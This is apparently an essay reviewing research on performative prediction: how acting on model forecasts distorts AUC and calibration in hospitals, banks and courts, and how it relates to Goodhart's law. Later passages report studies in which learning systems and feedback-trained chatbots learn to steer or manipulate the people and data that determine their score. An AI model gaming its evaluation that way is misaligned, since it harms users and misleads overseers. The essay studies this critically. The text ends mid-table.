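The general result assumes a deliberately simple set-up. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as having a fast-growing tumour. The treatment and the outcome are also yes-or-no, and the outcome may be good, like survival, or bad, like a heart attack. Under the old policy, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which falls between the two groups' predicted probabilities. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

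Treatment therefore changes for only one group. The lower-scoring group loses it if everyone was treated before, and the higher-scoring group gains it if no one was. The other group is treated as before, so any change in the AUC comes from the group whose treatment changed. The AUC rises if that group's outcome rate moves away from the other group's in the direction the model predicted, and falls if it moves the opposite way.

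For groups of equal size there is a short formula. If *g* is the outcome rate in the higher-scored group minus the rate in the lower-scored group, and *p* is the overall rate, then

AUC = 0.5 + *g* / (8*p*(1 − *p*)).

At the cancer centre, *g* rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.4, so the AUC became 0.5 + 0.4/1.92 = 0.71.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This differs from a self-fulfilling prediction as defined earlier, because it describes the model as a whole and includes models that change nothing. They call a model harmful if at least one group has worse outcomes than under the old policy. In this set-up, harm to one group also makes the average worse, because nothing changes for the other group.

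Their Proposition 5 applies when neither group is certain to have the outcome or to avoid it. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged, the AUC can't fall. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. Under Proposition 7, the model is harmful exactly when the new policy takes away a treatment that was helping a group or gives a group a treatment that hurts it.

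Neither proposition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records. Even if a hospital has tested a model thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and found an excellent AUC, acting on the predictions might not help patients.

The two propositions imply that a change in the AUC can't show whether patients were harmed. van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a treatment typically helps some patients more than others without harming any. Suppose a treatment helps both groups. Reserving it for the patients with the better outlook widens the gap between the groups' outcomes and raises the AUC, while reserving it for those with the worse outlook lowers the AUC. In either case, patients are better off than before if the hospital introduced the treatment for some of them, and worse off if it withdrew the treatment from some of them. So the direction in which the AUC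 moves shows only which patients are getting the treatment, which the hospital already knew.

The AUC is more informative when nobody knows whether the treatment helps the group whose care has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the eight possible cases. The version below uses survival as the good outcome and a heart attack as the bad one, and adds the reason for each verdict.

| Predicted outcome | Old policy | What changes | AUC | Effect on that group |
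|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treat everyone | Lower-scored group loses treatment | Rises | Fewer survive: harmful |
| Survival | Treat everyone | Lower-scored group loses treatment | Falls | More survive: beneficial |
| Survival | Treat no one | Higher-scored group gains treatment | Rises | More survive: beneficial |
| Survival | Treat no one | Higher-scored group gains treatment | Falls | Fewer survive: harmful |
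| Heart attack | Treat everyone | Lower-scored group loses treatment | Rises | Fewer heart attacks: beneficial |
| Heart attack | Treat everyone | Lower-scored group loses treatment | Falls | More heart attacks: harmful |
| Heart attack | Treat no one | Higher-scored group gains treatment | Rises | More heart attacks: harmful |
| Heart attack | Treat no one | Higher-scored group gains treatment | Falls | Fewer heart attacks: beneficial |

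The cancer centre is in the top row and the heart attack model is in the bottom row. Rising and falling AUCs are each harmful in two cases and beneficial in two.

A hospital with its own records has little need for this table. To calculate the AUC, it must have every patient's score and outcome, so it can check directly how survival changed in the group whose treatment changed. It doesn't need a theorem to see that a fall from 40% to 20% is alarming. The table is more useful to an outsider who has only the published AUCs and a description of the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it as a way to judge, after the fact, whether a model that went into use without proper testing may have done harm. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

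### How large the effect can be

van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran a simulation to see whether a harmful model with a rising AUC requires extreme assumptions. They tried about 4,600 combinations of group size, old policy, difference in prognosis and treatment effect. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by between 0.4 and 2.5, and this effect could differ between the groups. For the main results they kept only treatments that were beneficial on average, since regulators seldom approve others. Harmful models with a rising AUC still turned up, some with an increase of more than 0.1.

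Withdrawing a treatment can raise the AUC and lower survival even if the treatment works no better for the patients who lose it. In one setting from the paper's grid, the two groups are the same size and the treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 2.5 in both. When everyone gets it, 73% of one group and 60% of the other survive. If the hospital withdraws it from the group with the worse outlook, that group's survival drops to 38%. The AUC rises from 0.57 to 0.68, while survivors per 100 patients fall from 67 to 55.

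The simulation is good evidence that ordinary treatment effects are enough to produce the problem, but it used no patient data, so it cannot show how common the problem is in hospitals.

### What calibration adds

Calibration is better than the AUC at revealing that something has changed. In both examples, the model predicted a 40% chance of the outcome for the affected group, and only 20% had it. Checking calibration would reveal the discrepancy at the cancer centre, where the AUC did not indicate a problem. But the error has the same size and direction in both examples, so an evaluator who treats miscalibration as a defect would reject both models, even though one is causing deaths and the other is preventing heart attacks.

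Good calibration after deployment might be a sign of failure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove roughly this in their Theorem 10. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, the hospital uses it to treat one group and not the other, and it is still calibrated afterwards. Then, for each group, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

Because the model gives the two groups different scores, calibration on the old records means that each group's score equals its old outcome rate. Calibration after deployment means that the same score equals the group's new outcome rate, so the old and new rates must be equal. The difference between them is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment, so in each group either treatment did not change or it had no effect.

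van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions. That is too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. Suppose the cancer centre had done the reverse and withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, whom it wasn't helping. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Half the patients would also have been spared the side effects, which was the point of the exercise. What the theorem does rule out is that the model improved survival.

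### Does the result hold for more realistic models?

The proof relies on each score belonging to one group. Real models use many features, so different kinds of patients can have the same score, and errors can cancel out among them.

Suppose 100 previously untreated patients each have a 40% predicted risk of a heart attack. The hospital now gives them all a drug, which lowers the risk to 20% in the 50 younger patients and raises it to 60% in the 50 older ones. Ten younger patients and 30 older ones then have heart attacks, a total of 40, as predicted. The model is calibrated before and after, but the drug has prevented ten heart attacks and caused ten others. So the theorem in its original form does not hold with richer features.

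A weaker result holds for any number of features and however doctors decide whom to treat. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the overall outcome rate, and that average stays the same if the mix of patients does. So if the mix is unchanged and the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the overall outcome rate has not changed. Deployment may have helped some patients and hurt others, but it brought no net improvement in the predicted outcome.

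Perdomo and others use the term multicalibration for calibration within subgroups as well as overall. Checking for it would expose this particular problem, because 20% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones had heart attacks. The check works only for subgroups that someone has recorded and thought to examine.

### Models retrained on their own effects

Theorem 10 is about one fixed model that stays calibrated as the data change. Many institutions retrain their models on recent records, and the theorem doesn't apply to the retrained models.

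Suppose the hospital gives the heart attack drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%. After a year it retrains the model, which now predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk group and 10% for the others. The high-risk group is still above the threshold, so it keeps getting the drug, and 20% of its members have heart attacks. The retrained model is calibrated on the outcomes that follow from its use but not on the old records, where the same group had a rate of 40%, so the theorem's first condition fails. The hospital still has 15 heart attacks per 100 patients instead of 25.

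If the hospital's threshold for treatment is a predicted risk of 25%, the high-risk group comes off the drug when the retrained model predicts 20%. Its rate returns to 40%, it goes back on the drug after the next retraining, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to a vaccination campaign that makes influenza so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. For interventions that increase smoothly with the score, they show that predictions can either converge or end up alternating between two values as the model is repeatedly retrained. Even when they converge, the result is generally not the best one for patients.

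Retraining also makes the cancer model calibrated. It now predicts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, the centre still withholds radiotherapy from them, and 20% survive. Perdomo would call this model performatively stable, meaning that no alternative model under consideration would predict better on the data produced by using this one. An alternative might lead to different treatment and therefore different data, but the centre's new records contain no patient with a fast tumour who had radiotherapy. A retrained model can be calibrated whether its use does lasting good or lasting harm.

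Retrained predictions are also easy to misread. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician whose patient is predicted to live two months. If the clinician thinks the model learned from patients who had minimal treatment, aggressive treatment may seem worth trying. If the clinician thinks those patients had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care seems kinder. Nyberg and colleagues simulated perfectly rational decision-makers using a correctly specified model, and found that a single mistaken belief of this kind could make outcomes worse than with no model. Similarly, the retrained 20% risk of a heart attack is the risk with the drug, and a clinician who takes it for the risk without the drug may decide that the patient doesn't need the drug.

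### When the assumptions fail

van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the set-up simple on purpose. They leave continuous features, policies without a threshold and old policies that varied between patients to future work, along with harm to subgroups that the model's inputs don't identify.

The assumption about the old policy is probably the one that fails most often. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) states that most prediction models come from data in which doctors were already giving the treatment in question to some patients but not others. A new policy then changes the care of both groups at once.

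Two hypothetical clinics each have 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Both used to give radiotherapy to a random half of each group. In each clinic, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Both clinics then adopt the model and treat every patient with a slow tumour and none with a fast one. The clinics differ only in which group radiotherapy helps most.

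| | Slow tumours: survival without / with treatment | Fast tumours: survival without / with treatment | Survivors before, out of 200 | Survivors after, out of 200 | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 55% / 65% | 20% / 60% | 100 | 85 | 0.73 |
| Clinic 2 | 40% / 80% | 35% / 45% | 100 | 115 | 0.73 |

The model caused 15 additional deaths in one clinic and prevented 15 in the other, but comparing their AUCs would not show this difference because the AUCs matched both before and after the change.

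A change in the mix of patients can also change the AUC. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* shows that the AUC depends both on whether a model's predictions are valid and on how varied the patients are, so a change in the AUC alone doesn't identify the cause. If 80% of the cancer centre's patients had slow tumours instead of half, the AUC would be 0.56 instead of 0.60, even with the same treatment and survival rates in each group. Evaluators can check for this with a measure described in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*. It uses only the model and the new patients' features, not their outcomes, to calculate how well the model should discriminate among them if its predictions are still valid.

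Other changes that affect outcomes during the same period are harder to allow for. Suppose that while the hospital is introducing the heart attack drug, a stop-smoking programme cuts the low-risk group's rate from 10% to 3%. The AUC then rises from 0.70 to 0.71 instead of falling to 0.60. According to the eight-row table, a rise in this situation means the drug is harming people, even though it has halved their risk. Calibration can mislead too. If the high-risk group's untreated risk had meanwhile doubled to 80%, the drug would have brought it back to 40%, exactly as the model predicted, and Theorem 10 would seem to imply that the drug did nothing.

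Monitoring patients' outcomes directly is better than monitoring the AUC, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that in any before-and-after comparison, other changes, such as the smoking programme, can also affect the outcomes. They prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers see the predictions, because the programme would then affect patients in both arms.

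## Why is this a case of Goodhart's law?

A hospital that tracks a model's AUC is tracking a stand-in for what it cares about, such as its patients' survival. Goodhart's law is a well-known warning from economics about such stand-ins. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy because it had moved closely with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 that relationship had broken down in many countries. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

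*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own account, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It adds that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money a country had targeted. The popular version came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

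Both versions apply to predictive systems. In Goodhart's remark, the regularity is the link between a score and an outcome, and the pressure is whatever the institution does about high scores. The heart attack model fits this almost exactly. Once the hospital used high scores to prevent heart attacks, high scores were less often followed by heart attacks. In the popular version, the measure is post-deployment accuracy, and it becomes a target when an institution uses it to decide which model to keep or which vendor to pay.

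### What accuracy stands in for

Institutions use accuracy as a proxy for both knowledge of the case, or predictive validity, and better outcomes for the people concerned. In the 100-flag example, accuracy was the same in both worlds, even though the self-fulfilling world had little of either and the self-defeating world had plenty of both.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

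Regressional Goodhart is the hardest form to avoid. Choosing the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Suppose a school district tests ten dropout models that all have a true AUC of 0.70, and the measured AUCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured AUC will be about 0.73 on average. This would happen even if nobody acted on the predictions. When people do act on them, the effect of their actions also becomes part of the gap between accuracy and predictive validity, so the district will tend to favour models whose use pushes outcomes towards the predictions.

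In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This eventually happens in the urn model of police patrols. Early on, a good forecast of where officers will discover crime may reflect some knowledge of where crime happens. Once every patrol goes to District B, a forecast that all discoveries will be in B is perfectly accurate, and would be even if District A had nearly as much crime.

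The closest fit is causal Goodhart, in which the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model becomes inaccurate. This can happen even if nobody misunderstood anything. Normally, a forecaster knows the case, events unfold accordingly, and the record shows that the forecast was right. A bank that raises a borrower's interest rate interferes with the events, whereas a court that drops detained defendants from its evaluation interferes only with the record. The court is like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

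Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates their symptoms because they know that high-risk patients get extra follow-up care. A vendor whose contract depends on accuracy might advise its customers to act more firmly on every flag. The institution may not object. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success.

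The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs whenever acting on a prediction changes the outcome. The regressional and extremal variants appear once someone chooses AI systems by their accuracy, and the adversarial variant appears if someone stands to gain.

When monetary targets failed, economists could see it, because separate statistics for inflation and incomes showed that their relationship to the target had broken down. But there is no statistic for what would have happened to the flagged people had they not been flagged. The measure can therefore improve while it loses its meaning, as the AUC did at the cancer centre.

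### How accuracy rewards steering

The cancer centre changed its patients' outcomes without meaning to, but a forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on accuracy has a reason to change outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *r* that a borrower will default, and the bank's reaction makes the actual probability

*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*r*.

If the forecaster announces a default risk of 0%, the actual risk is 30%. If the forecaster announces 100%, the bank charges so much that the actual risk is 80%. In general, announcing a risk of *r* makes the actual risk 0.3 + 0.5*r*. The two are equal only when *r* = 0.6, and 60% of such borrowers then default.

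The bank scores forecasts by squared error, a standard measure for probabilities on which lower is better. The error is (1 − *r*)² if the borrower defaults and *r*² if not, so on average it is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*².

Substituting *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*r* cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.3 − 0.1*r*, so the error falls steadily as the forecaster announces a higher risk.

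| Announced probability | Borrowers who default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 0.20 |

The forecaster who announces that default is certain gets the best score, even though one borrower in five repays. This forecaster is badly calibrated and causes a third more defaults than the one who announces a 0.6 probability of default.

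The score allows this because the expected error is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (*r* − *p*)², which is the penalty for miscalibration. Raising the prediction from 0.6 to 1.0 pushes the default rate from 60% to 80%, which makes borrowers easier to predict. The first term falls from 0.24 to 0.16 while the second rises from 0 to 0.04, so the gain is twice as large as the penalty for exaggerating.

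Squared error normally rewards honest forecasts. If the risk stayed at 60% whatever the forecaster said, announcing 1.0 would score 0.40 on average, worse than the 0.24 for announcing 0.6. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that under such a measure, which statisticians call strictly proper, honesty is the only best response as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this guarantee can fail when forecasts do affect outcomes, and proposes other ways of scoring.

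Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the same trade-off as a sum of learning and steering. Suppose a bank currently announces 0.6 and is considering 1.0. The learning part is the new forecast's error on the bank's present borrowers, which is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast. The steering part is the change in error when the borrowers change, which is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The total is 0.20, which is lower than 0.24, so the bank's score improves even though the new forecast fits the present borrowers much worse.

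The score rewards certainty, and whether that hurts anyone depends on the case. For another type of borrower, *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*r*. The self-consistent forecast is 0.4, but the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1*r*, so the best announcement is 0. This lowers the default rate to 20%, which leaves these borrowers better off. Given the same announcement, the two types' default rates differ by only 10 percentage points, but the best-scoring forecaster drives them to 80% and 20%. With equal numbers of each type, the AUC is 0.60 under the self-consistent forecasts and 0.80 under the steering ones, even though the forecaster has no more information about either type.

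### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave these ideas general definitions in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction. Their distribution map, written D(θ), assigns to each possible model θ the data that would result from using it. In the example, the map turns an announcement *r* into a population of borrowers with a default rate of 0.3 + 0.5*r*. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces. In the example, this risk is 0.3 − 0.1*r*.

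The retrained cancer model was performatively stable, since no other model would have had a lower error on the data from the retrained model's use. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data from its own use.

Announcing 0.6 is stable because it leads to a 60% default rate, and no other single number fits that rate better. Announcing 1.0 is optimal but not stable. It leads to an 80% default rate, and on those records 0.8 would have had an error of 0.16 instead of 0.20. *Joint Scoring Rules* makes the related point that the best-scoring forecasts are typically unstable on reflection, which makes them much less useful for decisions. A forecaster who announces that default is certain still expects one borrower in five to repay, so anyone who takes the announcement at face value will be misled.

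The word "optimal" refers only to prediction error. In this example, the optimal forecast is the one that produces the most defaults.

An institution can check stability with its own records by retraining on them and seeing whether any model beats the current one. Checking optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A bank that finds nothing to improve in its records may have learned only that its model is stable.

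The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts depends on how strongly outcomes react to the forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues calculate this gap for a biased coin. Suppose there are two equally common types of case, with risks of 0.5 + *μ* and 0.5 − *μ* when the forecast is 50%. If the forecast leans away from 50%, the risk shifts in the same direction by a fraction *ε* of the lean. The stable forecasts then lean by *μ*/(1 − *ε*), and the optimal ones by *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

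The coin model also describes the two types of borrower, with *μ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.5. The stable lean is 0.1, which gives forecasts of 60% and 40%. The formula for the optimal lean divides by zero, so the forecaster minimizes error by forecasting 100% and 0%. With *μ* = 0.1 and a weaker reaction of *ε* = 0.25, the stable forecast for the riskier type is 63%. The optimal forecast is 70%, and 65% of that type then have the outcome. Exaggerating reduces the error only from 0.232 to 0.230, so the forecaster has little reason to do it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove more generally that, for suitably smooth measures of error, stable and optimal models lie close together if the data react weakly.

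### Pressure that nobody intends

Few banks would knowingly pay a forecaster to cause defaults. But ordinary maintenance can have some of the same effect.

Suppose 30% of borrowers defaulted before the bank used any model. The bank trains a model on those records and announces a default probability of 0.30, and 45% default. It retrains on the new records and announces 0.45, and 52.5% default. The next two rounds give default rates of about 56% and 58%, with each retraining halving the remaining distance to 60%. The default rate has roughly doubled, though the bank has only kept its model up to date.

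Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough compared with how sharply the error function curves. For squared error with one announced number, as here, this means the coefficient on *r* must be below 1. The result doesn't cover sudden jumps, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common in practice because decision-makers compare predictions with a threshold. The hospital put its high-risk patients on and off the heart attack drug indefinitely because its 25% threshold caused such a jump.

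In the loan example, retraining settles at 60% and never reaches the forecast that scores best. Even if the bank started by announcing 100%, retraining would lower its forecast to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and on toward 60%. This happens because each new model is fitted to data produced under the previous model, so the fitting doesn't account for the new model's own effect on borrowers.

Choosing among models by their record in use does give that credit. Suppose a head office lets three branches announce 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their errors are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, so it adopts 0.7 everywhere. The next year it tries 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and adopts 0.8. Two years later it reaches 1.0, and it has picked the most accurate option every time. Renewing the contracts of the most accurate vendors works the same way. So does promoting the staff whose predictions most often come true, because a caseworker who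 stops helping the clients they expect to fail will build up an excellent record.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found this difference between fitting and selecting in experiments with small learning systems. In the simplest experiment, an algorithm repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made that other number easier to predict.

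Algorithms trained in the ordinary way ignored the loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. The measure of performance stayed the same, but large populations often learned to guess one number wrong to make the other predictable. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more common.

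Leaving out the selection step isn't a complete safeguard. In another test, an algorithm could give up half a point in the current round to gain a whole point in the next, though the researchers had set it to value only the current round. As before, ordinary training worked as intended, but adding selection often led the algorithm to choose the long-term option. However, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is, chose that option 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without selection. It mostly repeated its last action, which had made the long-term option look better than it was.

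Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles users would click. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so an evaluator who checked only weaker systems would have missed it. Because the researchers built the simulation so that users' interests would drift, it is good evidence that selection can amplify such drift but doesn't show how much of it real services cause. Moving the algorithms between copies of the environment, so that each one's influence benefited the next, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

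Companies increasingly want to train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, which creates a related incentive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) simulated this training and found that, as ratings improved, models could learn to manipulate particular users in ways that standard evaluations might not detect. These models were trained for approval rather than accuracy, but in both cases a system can score better by influencing the people who determine its score. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that a forecasting model could start steering outcomes even if all its training data were historical, because a general tendency to seek accuracy, if training produced one, might carry over to settings where the model's answers affect events. This concern is reasonable but has not yet been demonstrated.

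### Changing people and learning about them

When an institution's predictions affect people, it learns less from them about everyone else, even if it has no interest in steering them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample works for a whole population when either may react to the predictions. One of its examples is an employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria before using it across Germany. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, the agency sends those people on training courses, and some of them find jobs as a result.

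They prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. In ordinary statistics, such limits shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Here that happens only if the share of people whose data changed in response to the predictions also shrinks towards zero. If the agency doubles its sample but keeps helping the same proportion of people, part of the uncertainty remains.

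To illustrate the limits, Rodemann and colleagues used records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The method guaranteed with 95% confidence that the model's error would be at most about 0.30 higher in the population than in the sample, on a scale where guessing 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.69. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this, and the 3% who had changed for the other 0.29. In a further simulation, the agency sent between 1% and 50% of people on courses, which they assumed always worked. The guarantee weakened as that share grew.

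These are worst-case limits, so a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the model gets worse. In the worst case, which seems unlikely, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the rest of the population defies them, as if every driver in San Francisco followed a navigation app's forecasts and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area did the opposite. The limits are loose because the method assumes almost nothing about how people react, and an agency that knew what its courses achieved could get tighter ones.

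Rodemann and colleagues recommend making predictions with the original model, which has the tightest guarantee, rather than following the habit of retraining on the latest data. They suggest using the later records to estimate how many people react. But an old model can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to its use. An agency could retrain on outcomes the predictions didn't affect if it kept a holdout group, a random set of cases in which nobody uses the prediction.

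### Is performative prediction more than Goodhart's law?

Kehrenberg and colleagues object to treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. They accept that the law covers some of their examples, such as the family that buys books to raise a pupil's predicted success, because the family is manipulating a measure. But the concert-goers who jam the country road aren't manipulating anything, because they are just driving home based on a forecast they believe.

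This is a good objection to the popular version of the law, which people often take as a warning about cheating, but it is less convincing against Goodhart's own remark, which doesn't mention cheating. The drivers rely on the regularity that the road with the shortest predicted time gets them home soonest, and this regularity fails because so many of them act on it. The windmill planner is in the same position, and Manheim and Garrabrant count the planner's case as a Goodhart effect.

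Kehrenberg and colleagues are right that performative prediction includes cases that Goodhart's law does not. In Merton's example, a rumour ruined a bank, but nobody was using the accuracy of rumours as a measure, so there was no proxy to corrupt. Goodhart's law also covers cases without predictions, such as the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The two overlap when an institution uses a score to control outcomes or uses accuracy to choose its models.

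The distinction affects how an institution should respond. It can fight manipulation by keeping its model's inputs secret, auditing its vendors and punishing fraud, but these measures would not have helped the bank that retrained its model every year. The default rate would still have climbed from 30% towards 60% even if the bank's borrowers, staff and vendor had all been honest.

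## What should be predicted and scored when predictions are acted on?

The bank that retrained its model every year first forecast that 30% of its borrowers would default, and 45% did. The forecast was exactly right for the default rate before the bank used a model, but much too low for the default rate at the interest rates the bank went on to charge. Judging its accuracy requires specifying which of these default rates it was meant to predict.

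An institution might want to predict any of at least four things. The table gives the correct forecast of each for a flagged person in the three worlds of the 100-flag example.

| What is predicted | Question it answers | No-effect | Self-fulfilling | Self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with no intervention | Who is at risk if we leave them alone? | 45% | 20% | 70% |
| Outcome under usual practice without the system | What would happen if we didn't have the system? | 45% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
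| Outcome under each available action (without / with) | What should we do for this person? | 45% / 45% | 20% / 45% | 70% / 45% |
| Outcome under the system as deployed | How many cases should we plan for? | 45% | 45% | 45% |

In the original example, usual practice was the same as no intervention. The second row shows a hypothetical case where they differ because staff used to act on a random half of these people.

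The number an institution needs depends on what it is deciding. A manager planning next year's budget needs the number of cases with the system running, which is 55 among the 200 people in every world. A manager considering ending the interventions needs the number without them, which is 55, 30 or 80 depending on the world.

Predictive validity, as defined earlier, concerns usual practice, which Liu, Raji and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang (2022). For a pretrial risk score, usual practice is the judge's own discretion. For housing vouchers, it is a set of priority categories, which Johnson and Zhang found to be a loose mix of health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. An agency deciding whether to buy a system should compare it with usual practice, not with doing nothing.

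### Risk under a policy that has ended

A model fitted to past records predicts outcomes under the practice in place when those records were made. If practice has since changed, its predictions may match none of the four rows.

Suppose 30% of defendants of a certain type used to miss their court dates. The court then starts texting everyone a reminder, and the figure drops to 15%. A model fitted to the old records still gives these defendants a 30% risk, so a judge who detains anyone above 25% will jail them even though their actual risk is now below that threshold. Since detained defendants can't miss court, the mistake won't show up in the new records. Raji and colleagues call such forecasts "zombie predictions", and point out that they tend to overestimate risk because institutions adopt measures that reduce it.

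The error goes the other way if the old practice was the one that helped. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied calls to a child welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether to open an investigation. If investigations have been protecting a certain type of child, the records show few of those children coming to harm, and a standard model rates them as low risk. A call worker who trusts the model will then not open the investigations that were keeping them safe.

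Coston and colleagues instead predict Y(0), the outcome if nobody investigates. They fit their model only to calls that nobody investigated, which works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They also score the model against Y(0), because scoring it against recorded outcomes can favour the wrong model. In their simulated data, 40% of cases would have had the bad outcome without treatment, but only 17% did, because more than half got a treatment that cut the risk by 90%. A model that predicted untreated risk correctly would therefore seem to overestimate risk more than twofold. The standard model scored better against the recorded outcomes but worse against the true Y(0), which the researchers knew because they had generated the data.

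The same reversal appeared in more than 30,000 real calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was another call about the child within six months. Nobody knows the true Y(0) for these children, so Coston and colleagues checked how well each model identified the children whom social workers later removed from their homes. If the county investigated the riskiest half of calls, as it roughly did already, the model of untreated risk would have flagged 73% of the removed children. The standard model would have flagged about 50%, the same as choosing calls at random. This is fairly strong evidence against the standard model, but the comparison measures agreement with social workers' later decisions, which could themselves have been wrong.

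The choice of target also affects whether a model seems fair. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Every pupil who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Judged against the actual exam results, all the model's false alarms are boys. An auditor comparing error rates would conclude that the model is biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted who would fail without tutoring and the girls missed the tutoring.

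### One forecast for each treatment

A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know the likely outcome under each one. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, built such forecasts from the records of 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant. For each patient, one model predicted the three-year risk of dying or becoming too sick to stay on the list if they never got a transplant, and another predicted the risk if they got one now. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

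Each forecast needs its own score, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between them. The forecasts of what would happen without a transplant had a c-index (a version of the AUC for outcomes that happen at different times) of 0.75, while the forecasts of what would happen with one had a c-index of only 0.56. So the method was good at telling which patients would do badly if they kept waiting, but little better than chance at telling which would do badly after surgery.

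Checking the no-transplant forecasts only on patients who never had a transplant can mislead, because treated and untreated patients usually differ. In simulations, Keogh and van Geloven found that this shortcut made a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. They instead give more weight to patients who resemble those missing from the comparison, which again requires records of whatever influenced the treatment decision. They also cite a review that identified 13 studies of prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

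### Risk or benefit?

An institution that has a forecast for each action can rank people by how much the action would help them instead of by their risk. In the notation used earlier, ranking by risk uses the average of Y(0) for people of a given type, and ranking by benefit uses the average of Y(0) − Y(1), which is how much the action lowers their rate of bad outcomes.

Suppose a school has three groups of 100 students and enough advisers for 100 students.

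| Group | Drop out without advising | Drop out with advising | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 6 |
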